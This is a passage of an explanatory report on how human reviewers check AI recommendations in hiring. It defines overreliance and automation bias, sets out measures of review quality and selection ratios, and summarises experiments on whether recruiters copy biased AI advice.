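# Designing human review of AI screening decisions so that reviewers reason rather than defer

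## AI-assisted screening and the part played by the human reviewer

Screening means sorting many people or cases into those that go forward and those that do not. Employers screen applicants before they interview any, child-welfare agencies screen reports of neglect before they investigate, and hospitals screen X-rays. In AI-assisted screening, software first produces a recommendation, which may be a score, a rank or a plain yes or no, and a human reviewer then accepts or overrules it. "Human-in-the-loop" is the usual name for an arrangement in which a person must act before the recommendation takes effect. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, describe it as the prevailing advice for using AI responsibly in hiring. The advice assumes that the reviewer will notice when the software is wrong.

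### One application, step by step

Dana, an invented applicant, applies for an analyst's job after three years away from work caring for a parent. She first answers a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether she has the legal right to work in the country. A wrong answer ends the application. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, does not count this as a decision about the applicant, because the software only enforces a fixed rule. Scoring comes next. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, part of its 2026 report on automated recruitment, employers use AI mostly at this early stage, before any recruiter has spoken to the applicant, and mostly for graduate schemes and other jobs that attract many applicants. The tools score CVs, written answers, interview transcripts or performance in online games.

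The score can come from a fairly simple procedure. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines records from one vendor, pymetrics, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. In effect, the model scored applicants from 0 to 1 on how much they played like the existing staff. The researchers treated a score above 0.5 as "recommend" and one below it as "do not recommend", and on average 41.8% of applications fell below 0.5. Some employers saw five tiers instead, or red, yellow and green labels.

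Suppose Dana's employer uses a tool like this on her written answers, and she scores 0.43. The recruiter opens a dashboard and sees a red label next to her name. Her answers and CV are one click away. The recruiter can accept the recommendation and reject her, or override it by moving her to the interview stage.

The positions in the pymetrics data drew an average of 2,404 applications each. At one minute per application, a recruiter would need 40 hours to read them all for a single vacancy. Bommasani and colleagues call this infeasible. That may be too strong, since reading only the applications below the cutoff would take about 17 hours, but employers buy the software precisely to avoid this work.

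The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a case study of what tends to happen instead. A hiring manager can see every candidate's answers and red, amber or green score, and she has been trained to review all of them. She starts with the greens, opens some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, she has rubber-stamped the red candidates, and the software alone made those decisions even though a person clicked the button. The ICO contrasts her with a recruiter who reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, along with other material such as CVs, before deciding on each candidate, although both employers could truthfully report that a human makes the final decision.

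### How widely employers use AI, and how often anyone checks its rejections

The US professional association SHRM surveyed 1,908 human resources (HR) professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. In 27% of their organisations, HR staff used AI for recruiting. That figure covers every recruiting use, including writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews, so the share that screens applicants with AI must be smaller.

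SHRM's respondents are also not representative of American businesses. They reported that 62% of their organisations used AI somewhere. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on a nationally representative survey from about the same months, puts the share of firms using AI in any business function at 18%, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Most firms are small, and many have no HR professional to survey. The share of firms using AI may understate how often applicants encounter it, because large organisations receive a great many of the applications, and 60% of the largest organisations in SHRM's sample had AI in their HR departments. Bommasani and colleagues cite a much higher figure from another publication, over 90% of US employers, but it covers "hiring algorithms" that screen or rank, a looser category that may well include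 older keyword filters.

Only vendors, who have products to sell, appear to have measured how often a person reviews the rejections, and their surveys disagree. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, while the ICO cites a survey of British HR staff in which 37% automated rejections entirely. The surveys used different questions and samples, and neither number deserves much weight.

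The ICO's own evidence is better, though it does not give a percentage. Its staff talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their tools only supported human decisions. The ICO concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement, and it frequently saw signs that hiring managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers. The employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding cannot be generalised to all British employers. But a company that knew its review was a formality would have had little reason to volunteer, which suggests that employers in general do no better.

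### The mistakes a reviewer is there to stop

The software can misjudge an individual candidate in two ways. It may recommend someone who cannot do the job, or it may give a low score to someone who would have done it well. An unsuitable candidate who gets through goes on to an interview, where somebody will probably notice. If the recruiter rejects a suitable candidate, that person leaves the process and the employer never finds out about the mistake. The review of low scores is therefore the only point at which anyone could catch this second error, but hiring managers tend to skip it.

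The other kind is a pattern that disadvantages a group. Suppose an employer advances 200 of 400 white applicants and 70 of 200 Black applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives a selection ratio of 0.7. Under US guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Yet each of the 130 rejections of Black applicants might look defensible to a recruiter who saw only that file.

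Even people with far more information than a recruiter can miss such patterns. Across all the pymetrics applications, the model recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of about 0.9, which would not usually cause concern. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to these positions. A recruiter would have had trouble even counting applicants by race, since about 60% had no race on record.

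Finding patterns is more naturally the job of a supervisor, a role easily confused with the reviewer's. A reviewer decides Dana's case before anything happens to her. A supervisor watches a system that acts by itself, checks rejection rates, complaints and perhaps a sample of files, and intervenes by moving the cut-off or switching the system off. The supervisor can discover the ratio of 0.7 but will probably never hear of Dana. It is the reviewer, who doesn't see the ratio, who can find out that her three-year gap has an ordinary explanation. In practice the two roles blur, as when a manager who is called a reviewer approves a thousand red labels with one click, which is at best a supervisor's work.

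The ICO accepts that managers and psychologists often help to design the software's scoring, but it does not count this as human involvement in the decision, because they do it long before any particular candidate applies.

### Heuristic and analytical reasoning

Dual-process theory divides thinking into two kinds. Heuristic reasoning is fast and relies on shortcuts, while analytical reasoning is slow and weighs the evidence of the case at hand. Daniel Kahneman made the distinction famous under the names System 1 and System 2. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, who developed much of the theory, came to prefer "Type 1" and "Type 2" because neither kind corresponds to a single system in the brain. As *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) summarises the theory, people rely on shortcuts for most of the day, usually with good results, and seldom reason analytically because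 it takes more effort.

A recruiter who sees Dana's red label, remembers that the system is usually right, and clicks "reject" is reasoning heuristically. So is one who never looks at the label but advances her because her CV lists a famous employer. A recruiter reasoning analytically would read Dana's answers, compare them with the job's requirements, notice the three-year gap, and ask whether it could have lowered her score despite having no bearing on how well she would do the work.

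Quick judgments can be sound. Buçinca and colleagues point out that shortcuts built on long experience are an important part of expertise. Someone who has hired analysts for twenty years may correctly recognize within seconds that an answer is bluff, and making that person write a paragraph about it could only add delay. Experts' shortcuts also fail at times, even when the stakes are high. But people can also use slow, careful thinking to defend a conclusion they have already reached. A recruiter who dislikes career gaps can read Dana's file with great care and find three respectable reasons to reject her, none of which the recruiter would have raised about a candidate they liked. The careful reading leaves the prejudice intact and supplies arguments for it. Reviewers need to pay attention to evidence that could change their minds, and the time they spend is only a rough sign that they are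 doing so.

Doctors worked on the problem before designers of AI systems did. In the early 2000s, Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, argued for "cognitive forcing strategies" that make a clinician stop and consider what a first impression has left out. Hospitals have since tried checklists, diagnostic time-outs and similar steps at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI recommendations and called their versions cognitive forcing functions. One of these has people make their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation.

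### Four terms, applied to Dana

Suppose Dana is well qualified and the red label is wrong. If the recruiter accepts the label, that is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong recommendation. Suppose instead that the label is right because Dana lacks a skill the job requires, but the recruiter advances her anyway out of a general distrust of software. That is underreliance, which means rejecting a correct recommendation. Both terms describe how a decision turned out, so nobody can apply them without knowing whether the recommendation was correct.

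Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes a common distinction between two kinds of error it leads to. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information, as when the recruiter rejects Dana because of the label alone. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alert. If the dashboard lists only the top fifty candidates and Dana is number 400, the recruiter makes this error by never looking for her.

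Many writers, including Romeo and Conti, use "automation bias" and "overreliance" almost interchangeably, but either can occur without the other. A recruiter who never opens a red file shows automation bias on every one, including the many where the label is right and no harm follows. Another recruiter may read Dana's whole file, weigh it honestly, and still agree with a bad recommendation. This is overreliance by the definition above, but it doesn't involve automation bias, and telling this recruiter to slow down would not help.

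Selective adherence means following recommendations mainly when they agree with one's beliefs or stereotypes. Romeo and Conti attribute a similar pattern to confirmation bias, the habit of seeking out and remembering whatever supports an existing view. People may rely too much on a model that reinforces their biases and too little on one that would correct them, especially when they are sure of their own judgement and know little about how the AI works.

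We can't tell from Dana's file alone whether the recruiter defers to every label or only to those that fit a stereotype. Suppose a second applicant, Mark, has the same score, red label and three years spent caring for a parent, and the recruiter believes that women who leave work for their families will leave again. The recruiter accepts Dana's label within seconds, but Mark's seems odd, so the recruiter opens his file, finds the explanation for the gap and overrides the recommendation. A recruiter with only automation bias would have rejected both applicants.

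## How to measure whether a review catches errors and bias

An employer who wonders whether its recruiters would have caught the mistake about Dana usually has only one figure, the share of the software's recommendations they accept. A high share is very little evidence of how well they review. Recruiters could accept 94% of recommendations because the software is nearly always right and they found little to change after reading every file, or because they opened none of the files.

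An acceptance rate that matches the software's accuracy is hardly more informative. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider ten yes-or-no decisions, of which the AI gets seven right. A reviewer who accepts seven recommendations and reverses three may have found all three mistakes, making all ten final decisions right. But if all three reversals fall on correct recommendations, only four final decisions are right. Reversing three at random leaves 5.8 right on average, fewer than the seven that come from accepting every recommendation.

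### Four outcomes

To learn more, the employer has to know which recommendations were right. Take 100 applications, and suppose that the AI is right about 80 of them and that a recruiter accepts 90 of its recommendations:

| | Recruiter accepts | Recruiter overrules |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right (80)** | 76, correct acceptance | 4, underreliance |
| **AI wrong (20)** | 14, overreliance | 6, correct override |

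The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The underreliance rate is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrules, here 4 of 80, or 5%. After the review, 82 decisions are right, because the recruiter accepted 76 right recommendations and reversed 6 wrong ones. That is only two more than if the recruiter had accepted every recommendation.

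The acceptance rate mixes these numbers together. If *a* is the share of recommendations that are right, *u* the underreliance rate and *v* the overreliance rate, then

acceptance rate = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*v*.

In the table, the recruiter agrees with the software 90% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90). Agreement would rise to about 94% if the employer bought software that was right 95% of the time and the recruiter reviewed its decisions as before. It would also rise to 94% if the software stayed the same and the recruiter caught two of the twenty mistakes instead of six.

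Published figures are not always comparable, because researchers use different denominators. Schoeffer and colleagues count each outcome as a share of all decisions, so they would report this recruiter's wrong acceptances as 14% rather than 70%.

### Catching mistakes or just overruling more often

Overreliance and underreliance rates are each easy to improve at the expense of the other. A recruiter who rejects every recommendation has an overreliance rate of zero. Yet *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice, found that 13 reported an overreliance rate and only eight reported an underreliance rate.

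The employer wants to know whether recruiters overrule wrong recommendations more often than right ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats this as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer has to distinguish wrong recommendations from right ones. The recruiter in the table overrules 30% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, which shows some ability to tell them apart. A recruiter who overruled 30% of all recommendations would catch just as many mistakes, but would also overrule so many right ones that only 62 of the 100 decisions would be correct.

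A combined score can rise even when reviewers get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The explanations made people somewhat more willing to accept advice, and the study found no sign that this effect depended on whether the advice was right. When most advice is right, accepting more of it is enough to raise the score.

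Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual rates of accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones can point to the wrong remedy. Suppose a recruiter and the AI disagree on 100 applications, and the AI is right in 70 cases and the recruiter in the other 30. The recruiter sides with the AI in 60 cases, chosen more or less at random, and makes 54 right decisions. This recruiter accepts 60% of the wrong recommendations and rejects 40% of the right ones, so overreliance looks like the bigger problem, even though always following the AI would have produced 70 right decisions.

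Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person's choices with those of a perfectly rational person who has the same information. Suppose a careful reader could tell from the files that in 25 of the 100 cases the recruiter's own view has a 70% chance of being right, while in the other 75 the AI is right five times out of six. The rational person overrules the AI in those 25 cases and gets 80 decisions right. If that person had to side with the AI only 60 times, as our recruiter did, they would get at most 70 right. The recruiter got 54 right, 26 fewer than the ideal. Of those 26, 10 come from following the AI too rarely and 16 from overruling it in the wrong cases.

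Guo and colleagues suggest different remedies for the two losses. People with a mistaken idea of the AI's accuracy may only need to see its record, while those who know the record but still choose badly may need better information about each case or a stronger push to think about it.

### Asking for the reviewer's own judgement first

All of this requires knowing what the recruiter would have decided alone. If a recruiter and the AI both reject Dana, the recruiter may have followed the AI's label or reached the same view independently. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) solve this by having people decide once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards.

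With a right or wrong answer at each of the three steps, there are eight possible sequences. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the person's first answer matches the advice, since nobody can tell from those whom the person relied on. They build two measures from the rest:

- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.
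- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the right answer.

If the recruiter reads Dana's file, decides to interview her, and keeps that decision after seeing the mistaken red label, RSR goes up. A perfect reviewer would score 1 on both measures, though Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve this.

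In a test of the measures, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI classified half of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. RSR was about the same in both groups, at 71.9% without the highlighting and 69.5% with it.

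Schemmer and colleagues read the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. Without highlighting, people gave up a right answer for wrong advice about 28% of the time and a wrong answer for right advice about 30% of the time. They switched about equally often in both cases, which is what we would expect from people who are stubborn and can't tell good advice from bad. Their unaided accuracy was about 55%, barely better than guessing. With highlighting, the figures were 31% and 39%, so the explanations may have helped a little. RSR and RAIR are useful mainly as a pair, because a high value on only one of them proves little.

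Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice also has drawbacks as a test. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people at work often make no separate decision before the advice arrives, and that someone who has committed to an answer may cling to it. Deciding first is also one of the cognitive forcing functions that Buçinca and colleagues tested, so measuring this way may change the reviewers' behaviour. Recruiters who see a red label as soon as they open the dashboard could do worse than they would in a two-step test. Yet 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a process with two or more steps, and 20 relied on lay participants.

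The discarded cases leave a serious gap in measuring bias. If the recruiter distrusts career gaps and the software has learned to mark them down, both will reject Dana at once, and neither RSR nor RAIR will count the case. Raees and Papangelis show that this would count as overreliance under older definitions. An employer could have recruiters with excellent scores on both measures who still turn away the same kind of applicant every time, so the employer also has to check who gets through.

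### What overrides do to a gap between groups

Suppose the AI recommends a share *r* of a group, and a reviewer reverses a share *o* of all decisions, picking them at random. The reviewer takes away *ro* of the group by reversing recommendations to advance, and adds (1 − *r*)*o* by reversing rejections. The final share who advance is

*r* − *ro* + (1 − *r*)*o* = *r* + *o*(1 − 2*r*).

The last term is negative when *r* is above one half and positive when *r* is below it, so random reversals pull every group's *r* towards 50%. This narrows the gap between groups even if the reviewer cannot tell who is qualified.

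Take two groups, A and B, in which 45% of applicants are qualified. The AI recommends 60% of Group A and 30% of Group B, a selection ratio of 0.50. Assume that its only errors are the 15 points too many in Group A, all of them unqualified, and the 15 points too few in Group B, all of them qualified. Here is what different kinds of review would do:

| Review | Group A advances | Group B advances | Selection ratio | Decisions that are right |
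|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 0.50 | 85% |
| Reverses 10% at random | 58% | 34% | 0.59 | 78% |
| Reverses 32% at random | 54% | 43% | 0.80 | 63% |
| Finds two thirds of the errors, reversing 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 95% |

A reviewer who reverses decisions at random must overturn about a third of them to reach the 0.80 ratio in the US guidance, which ruins much of the screening. Reversing 50% at random would bring the ratio to 1, because each applicant's result would be equivalent to a coin toss. A reviewer who finds two thirds of the errors reaches 0.80 with less than a third as many overrides, and the decisions improve.

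Overrides can also widen the gap between groups. Suppose the recruiter who opened Mark's file but not Dana's reverses the rejections of 10% of all Group A applicants and none in Group B. Group A now advances at 70%, and the ratio falls to 0.43. Which decisions a reviewer reverses matters far more than how many, so some tools are designed to choose the cases for review.

The example is easier than real screening in several ways. Real software would also make errors that cancel out within a group, advancing one unqualified applicant for each qualified one it rejects. If it wrongly advanced 10% of each group and wrongly rejected another 10%, a reviewer who found two thirds of all errors would still bring the ratio to 0.80, but would have to reverse 23% of decisions to do it. The example also assumes that the reviewer never reverses a correct recommendation. Finding two thirds of errors is difficult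 too. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode about 40% of wrong advice, though on a different task. At that rate, the ratio here would reach only 0.67.

### Comparing applicants with similar qualifications

The two groups in the example were equally qualified, and an employer can't take that for granted. Conditional demographic parity drops the assumption. It requires that, among applicants with comparable qualifications, the chance of selection does not depend on group. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a study of Danish recruitment, express it as a ratio:

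P(selected | group *a*, *Q*) / P(selected | group *b*, *Q*),

where *Q* is the set of applicants to compare. A value of 1 means parity, and a value below 1 means that group *a* is losing out. If *Q* includes everybody, this is just one group's selection rate divided by the other's.

The choice of *Q* can reverse the verdict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a licence, which 60 of the men and 30 of the women hold. If the AI recommends only half the licence holders of each sex, 30% of men and 15% of women advance. The plain ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.5, but among licence holders the ratio is 1. Now suppose that 30 men and 60 women hold the licence, and the AI recommends 24 licence holders of each sex. The plain ratio is 1, although 80% of licensed men advance and only 40% of licensed women do.

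The licence is a fair condition because people can't do the job without it. But someone has to decide what counts as a qualification, and they can get it wrong. An employer that compared only applicants with "no career gaps" might find parity between men and women because it had excluded Dana and everyone like her.

### Why employers often lack the data

An employer can calculate an acceptance rate from a log of recommendations and final decisions. To calculate the overreliance rate, it also needs to know which recommendations were right, which is very hard to establish in hiring because rejected applicants never do the job. Even the job portal that Kaya and Bogers studied does not know whether companies hire the candidates its recruiters contact. A decent substitute would be to have experienced recruiters judge a random sample of files without seeing the AI's labels, and treat their judgments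 as correct. However, these recruiters may share the prejudices that the employer is trying to detect.

Some newer tools don't give a verdict. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, note that a language model may set out arguments for both options, and that a person can accept its arguments while rejecting its conclusion. When a chatbot's summary of Dana's CV dwells on her three years away, the recruiter has no recommendation to accept or overrule, but the summary may well decide the outcome. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest also recording other behaviour, such as whether people click through to the sources, which for a recruiter would mean the CV itself.

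To compare groups, an employer has to know which group each applicant belongs to. The Danish portal stopped asking new job seekers for their age and gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take them into account. Kaya and Bogers then had to infer gender from first names, which gave no answer for 5.5% of people in their tests. An employer can avoid this problem by collecting the information and showing it only to the people who check for bias, but applicants may still decline to give it.

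Even with complete records, small numbers make the selection ratio unstable. If 50 men and 50 women apply for a post and the recruiter interviews five men and four women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8. If the recruiter interviews one fewer woman, it falls to 0.6. The employer can get a steadier figure by pooling many vacancies, but this can hide disparities in individual vacancies, as in the pymetrics data.

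## What reviewers do with biased recommendations in hiring

Researchers can avoid most of these problems in an experiment because they choose the applicants and decide how biased the recommendations will be. But studies of biased advice in hiring have so far disagreed. Wilson and colleagues found that Americans recruited online copied an AI's racial bias almost exactly. In a European Commission study, HR and banking professionals mostly ignored the AI, yet their choices shifted towards the people it favoured. Recruiters at the Danish job portal that Kaya and Bogers studied contacted a more even mix of men and women than the AI had recommended.

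### Choosing among equally qualified candidates

Wilson and colleagues recruited 575 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and got usable data from 528. For each of four vacancies, participants read a job description and five CVs, then picked three candidates to interview. They had four minutes, after which the CVs disappeared.

Four of the five candidates were qualified. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth had a CV written for a different occupation, so anyone who chose him was probably not paying attention. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships signalled their race. For example, one might be called Jamal Washington and have been treasurer of a Black student union. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, 40 other people rated them, and the researchers kept the four with the most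 similar ratings for each job.

The researchers simulated the AI as well. Participants always filled the first vacancy without recommendations. For the other three, they saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The neutral AI recommended one White candidate and one from the other group. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. To make the moderate bias realistic, the researchers ran CVs through three existing language models and copied the models' preferences. About 74% of the resulting recommendations for high-status jobs favoured White candidates. Some participants saw these biases reversed.

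For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, the results were as follows. The last column converts them into selection ratios.

| AI's advice | Probability of favouring White candidates | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Neutral | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Moderately pro-White | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Severely pro-White | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Moderately against White candidates | 0.25 | 0.71 |
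| Severely against White candidates | 0.09 | 0.57 |

The figure of 0.90 means that participants under severe pro-White advice chose two White candidates and one non-White candidate in 90% of the trials analysed, not that 90% of the people selected were White. The researchers discarded every trial in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, so each remaining trial ended with either that split or the reverse. If *p* is the probability of favouring White candidates, then White candidates advance at a rate of (1 + *p*)/2 and the others at (2 − *p*)/2. With *p* at 0.90, those rates are 95% and 55%.

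Even if reviewers had followed every recommendation, the ratio would have been 0.50, because the AI recommended only two people and reviewers had to choose a third from those it had not recommended. An employer with two interview slots could have ended up interviewing no non-White candidates. The moderate bias deserves more attention than the severe one because it came from real models, and it also lowered the ratio below 0.8.

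Results were similar for low-status jobs, such as housekeeper or usher. Severely biased recommendations raised the probability that participants favoured White candidates to 0.85 when the AI favoured those candidates, and lowered it to 0.14 when the AI was biased against them. Participants therefore followed the AI whether its advice matched or contradicted the stereotype that links White people with high-status work, which prejudice alone would not explain.

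Even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were influenced by them. When the recommendations were severely biased against White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour those candidates than they were without AI. Among people who said the recommendations had not mattered to them, severe bias changed choices by 4% on average when it matched the stereotype, but by 49.3% when it contradicted the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that bias matching the stereotype was easier to recognise. These results are exploratory and come from small subgroups, however, and participants gave their opinions only after making their choices.

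### The association test

Half of the experiment concerned a possible remedy, the implicit association test, which some employers already use in training on unconscious bias. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into pairs of categories, here race and social status. A person who sorts faster when "White" shares a key with "high status" supposedly associates the two. Some participants took the test, which lasted about five minutes, before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards.

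Taking the test first made choices less stereotypical. For high-status jobs, the preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. For low-status jobs, the preference for Asian candidates fell by 12.6%. The overall interaction between task order and job status was statistically significant, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was.

An employer should be cautious about buying the test on this evidence. The significant interaction involved the job's status, not the AI's advice, so it does not show that the test made people better at resisting a biased AI. They may have become more careful about race in general. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices either, which makes it doubtful that the test worked by revealing a personal bias. It may have served as a reminder, and the effect of a reminder would be easiest to detect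 five minutes later. For a recruiter who took the test at a training day, the effect might fade within months.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

Because the four qualified candidates were equally good, no choice among them was wrong, even when participants followed the AI. This experiment therefore can't be used to calculate an overreliance rate. One person who can't decide between four good CVs in four minutes can sensibly let the software decide, but harm arises when thousands of people let the same software decide.

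The experiment tested close calls, so it doesn't show whether participants would have rejected a clearly better candidate because the AI recommended it. But close calls are common in screening, particularly for graduate jobs where hundreds of applicants meet the requirements and the employer can interview only twenty. Biased recommendations would do a great deal of damage there if reviewers used them to choose between similar candidates.

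Most participants were not recruiters. About 39% reported a small amount of experience in hiring or managing people. Participants were paid a flat $8.65, regardless of how well they chose. In 345 of the 2,300 trials (15%), they picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. The researchers excluded those trials, so the published figures come from trials in which people were more attentive. They also excluded 429 trials because of an error in the recommendations shown to the first participants, which left 1,526.

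The trial without AI came first, which is a weakness because people may choose differently after some practice. This hardly matters for high-status jobs, because the neutral trial came at a random point among the later three and gave almost the same result, and results under severely biased advice differed sharply from both. The baseline is less certain for low-status jobs. The probability of favouring White candidates was 0.41 without AI and 0.54 with neutral advice, a difference that could be due to chance, and results under moderate pro-White advice differed significantly only from those without AI.

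### Professionals who knew that the AI could discriminate

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) is a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. Its participants were people who hire or lend for a living, rather than online volunteers, and they had a financial incentive to choose well.

The researchers first needed applicants whose ability they could check. They recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany (coincidentally the same number as in the American experiment) and gave them five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Participants averaged 61 correct sums. They also played a game in which each received a loan of 100 points, invested it to get 300, and decided how much to repay.

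The researchers trained AI models on the results. A "fair" version used age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence, which stood in for an interview. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants. HR staff chose which applicant to hire for the adding task, and bankers chose which to lend to. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic AI. The AI graded each characteristic from two minuses to two pluses and gave an overall grade underneath. A participant with the generic AI could see a plus beside "male" and a minus beside "female".

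The researchers also told these participants that the AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. One of the comprehension questions was whether the system discriminated. Few recruiters will get such a clear warning from a vendor.

Participants followed the two versions equally, so the warning made no measurable difference. But neither version influenced them much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a news summary of the study, reports that participants followed both versions equally but not how weak the influence was.

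### Some of the bias and almost none of the accuracy

Participants earned less by ignoring the AI than they would have by following it. HR staff earned four points for each correct sum by the person they hired, minus a wage of 100 points, and 100 points were worth €4.30. With the generic AI, the people they hired averaged 59.9 correct sums, which paid about €6.00. The people the AI recommended averaged 64.8, which would have paid about €6.85. With the fair AI, following the recommendations would have added about 20 cents.

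The models were trained on the same 528 people whom the participants were choosing between, so they would probably have done worse with new applicants. For these applicants, though, the advice was good, and participants had no better alternative. Those without AI hired people who averaged 59.1 sums, no better than chance.

The 55% is therefore not evidence of healthy scepticism, which should have led to better choices and did not. The professionals who worked without AI also discriminated, choosing the woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time.

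With the generic AI, choices moved towards men, but accounts differ on how far. According to the peer-reviewed version, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. One passage of the full report makes the milder claim that participants discriminated less against men, and describes male participants turning against women. In both versions, choices also moved against Italians.

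The evidence is stronger for nationality than for gender. The preference for women also disappeared with the fair AI, which gave no grade for gender, so part of the change may have come from receiving any advice at all. Perhaps participants who looked at grades for income and education paid less attention to gender. When Gaudeul and colleagues separated the effects of the individual grades, the grade for gender had only a marginal influence, while the grade for nationality clearly moved choices towards Germans.

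Advice that people mostly ignored could still make them discriminate, because their own preferences partly cancelled out while the AI nudged everyone in the same direction. About half said beforehand that they would favour men, and Germans and Italians each leaned towards their own compatriots. The 477 people who used the generic version made 5,724 choices in total, enough for a small, consistent nudge to become detectable.

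The gender results suggest some selective adherence, meaning that participants followed the AI more when it suited them. The AI that favoured men shifted male participants' choices more than female participants' choices. The full report contradicts itself on nationality, placing the larger shift among Italians in one passage and among Germans in another. A separate analysis found that people who said they preferred women, or Italians, were more likely to choose them, and that this tendency was about equally strong with either AI and with none. On balance, the AI's bias seems to have added to people's own preferences without strengthening them.

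Participants who used the generic AI rated it just as fair as others rated the fair one, even though the researchers had told them what it did. How much participants said they relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they followed it. An employer will therefore learn very little by asking its recruiters whether the software influences them.

The researchers later interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, who saw themselves as representing their employer's point of view and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The volunteers also thought they were better than an AI at judging "soft" qualities, such as how someone performs in an interview. The group is too small to represent the profession, but their answers suggest why a warning about discrimination might not be enough. A recruiter who believes the company wants a certain kind of person may see a biased recommendation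 as correct.

### Recruiters who could search for themselves

Kaya and Bogers studied how recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex, so he had access to records that outsiders rarely see, but he also has an interest in how those records look.

Jobindex recruiters search for candidates instead of screening applications. A recruiter takes a vacancy from a queue, looks for suitable people in a database of more than 180,000 CVs, and contacts about 23 of them to suggest that they apply. Since 2023, the first screen has shown 100 candidates recommended by an AI. The recruiter can examine or skip this list, then search with keywords and filters. The search results hide names, photos, birth dates and gender.

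The researchers compared how often women and men were selected:

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's full list of 100 | 0.64 |
| The AI's top candidates, as many as the recruiter contacted | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Contacted through a search after seeing the list | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.85 |

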